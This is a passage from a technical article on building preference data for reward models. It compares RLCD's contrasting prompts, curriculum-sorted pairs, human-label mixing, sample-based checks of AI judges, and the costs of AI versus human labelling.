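RLCD benefits from the contrast between its two prompts as well as from a well-written p+. When Yang and colleagues used RLCD's p+ prompt to generate both responses for the AI-judging method, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD's policy in 71% to 90% of comparisons. But a stronger contrast also makes the pairs easier to tell apart.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) sorts training pairs by difficulty. Contrasting prompts give easy pairs, two responses to an ordinary prompt give hard ones, and one response of each kind gives a "bridging" pair of intermediate difficulty. Bridging pairs usually need no judge, but their labels should be less accurate than those of easy pairs. In RLCD's simple error model, if an ordinary response falls halfway between the p+ and p− responses on average, substituting it for one of them halves the contrast. That would lower label accuracy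 from 98% to 86%, or from 68% to 59%.

Yang and colleagues suggest weakening the contrast between RLCD's two prompts when a larger model writes the responses. They expect a larger model's responses to the same prompt to vary less in quality, so the quality gap between the two prompts' responses would be larger relative to that variation. They also expect larger models to judge close pairs more accurately. They did not test this suggestion, and their RLCD experiments used the same pairs of prompts for the 7B and 30B models.

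Their own measurements are a reason for caution, since the reward model that checked RLCD's labels agreed with no more than 74% of them, even at 30B. Unless that model made many mistakes, the contrast was still too weak, and weakening it further would have produced more wrong labels. The advice to weaken it makes more sense for a developer who has a good judge to label the closer pairs.

Lee and colleagues found little sign that easy pairs are a problem in reasoning tasks. As they used more capable models for the preferred solutions, mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science and programming, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. This result may not extend to contrasting prompts, because a more capable model can be better in many useful ways at once, while a stronger "unhelpful" prompt may only produce sillier answers.

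### Adding human labels

Yang and colleagues also mixed 20% human-labelled pairs into the 7B data for both RLCD and AI judging. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD's policy, but less often:

| GPT-4 prefers RLCD | No human labels | 20% human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness requests | 71.0% | 59.4% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 55.8% |

The human labels seem to have made up for much of the 7B judge's weakness. Both methods in the experiment received human labels, so the comparison does not show how much the labels improved RLCD.

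Simply mixing in correct labels may not overcome a strong artefact. If the developer replaced a random 20% of the inferred labels in the stock-opening example with correct ones, 70% of the labels would still be wrong on pairs where only the bad response has the opening. The developer would have to replace more than 43% of the labels before most of the labels on those pairs were correct. A smaller number of correct labels could do more if the developer used them to find and correct errors in the inferred labels.

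### Checking a sample first

A trusted sample can also help the developer choose a remedy if an AI judge labels the same pairs, with the responses shown in both orders. Neither the judge nor the people who label the sample should be told which prompt or model produced each response. The developer can then compare how often the inferred labels and the judge's labels are wrong within each group of pairs, counting ties separately.

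The developer can group pairs by whether the better response is clearly longer, clearly shorter or about the same length. For refusals, the developer should group pairs by which response refuses and whether the request was harmful, because refusing is right for a question about how to break into a shed but wrong for one about a wine stain. For style, the developer can group pairs by which response has features such as headings, bullet points, apologies and stock openings.

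| Result in the sample | Sensible first step |
|---|---|
| The inferred label is usually right in every group | Keep the labels and perhaps correct for random error |
| The label is usually wrong in some group, but the AI judge is usually right in all of them | Use the judge's verdicts instead of the labels |
| Both are usually wrong in the same group | Remove the feature, change the prompts or collect human labels for that group |
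| Most pairs are ties | Strengthen the contrast and generate new pairs |

Error rates measured on small groups of pairs are imprecise. With 90 pairs and an error rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the measured rate should be below roughly 40% before the developer trusts that most of the group's labels are correct. The same groups are useful for testing the finished reward model, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that good accuracy on a general benchmark is necessary for successful reinforcement learning but does not guarantee it.

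Cost is now rarely a good reason to avoid AI judging. In Soumik's tests, the most accurate set-up used Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost about $0.001 per comparison, while the best one with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015. At those prices, judging 100,000 pairs would cost $100 to $1,500, though long responses would cost more. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that combining eight scores from a small model with explicit criteria was as accurate (81.5%) as using eight scores from a full-sized one, at about a quarter of the cost.

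Human judgement is far more expensive than an AI judge. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour. Each pair took about 12 minutes because the annotators explained their verdicts on five qualities, so it cost about $5. At that rate, human labels for all 100,000 pairs would cost $500,000, and a sample of 770 would cost $3,850, more than having an AI judge compare the whole dataset. A single verdict without explanations should take less time.
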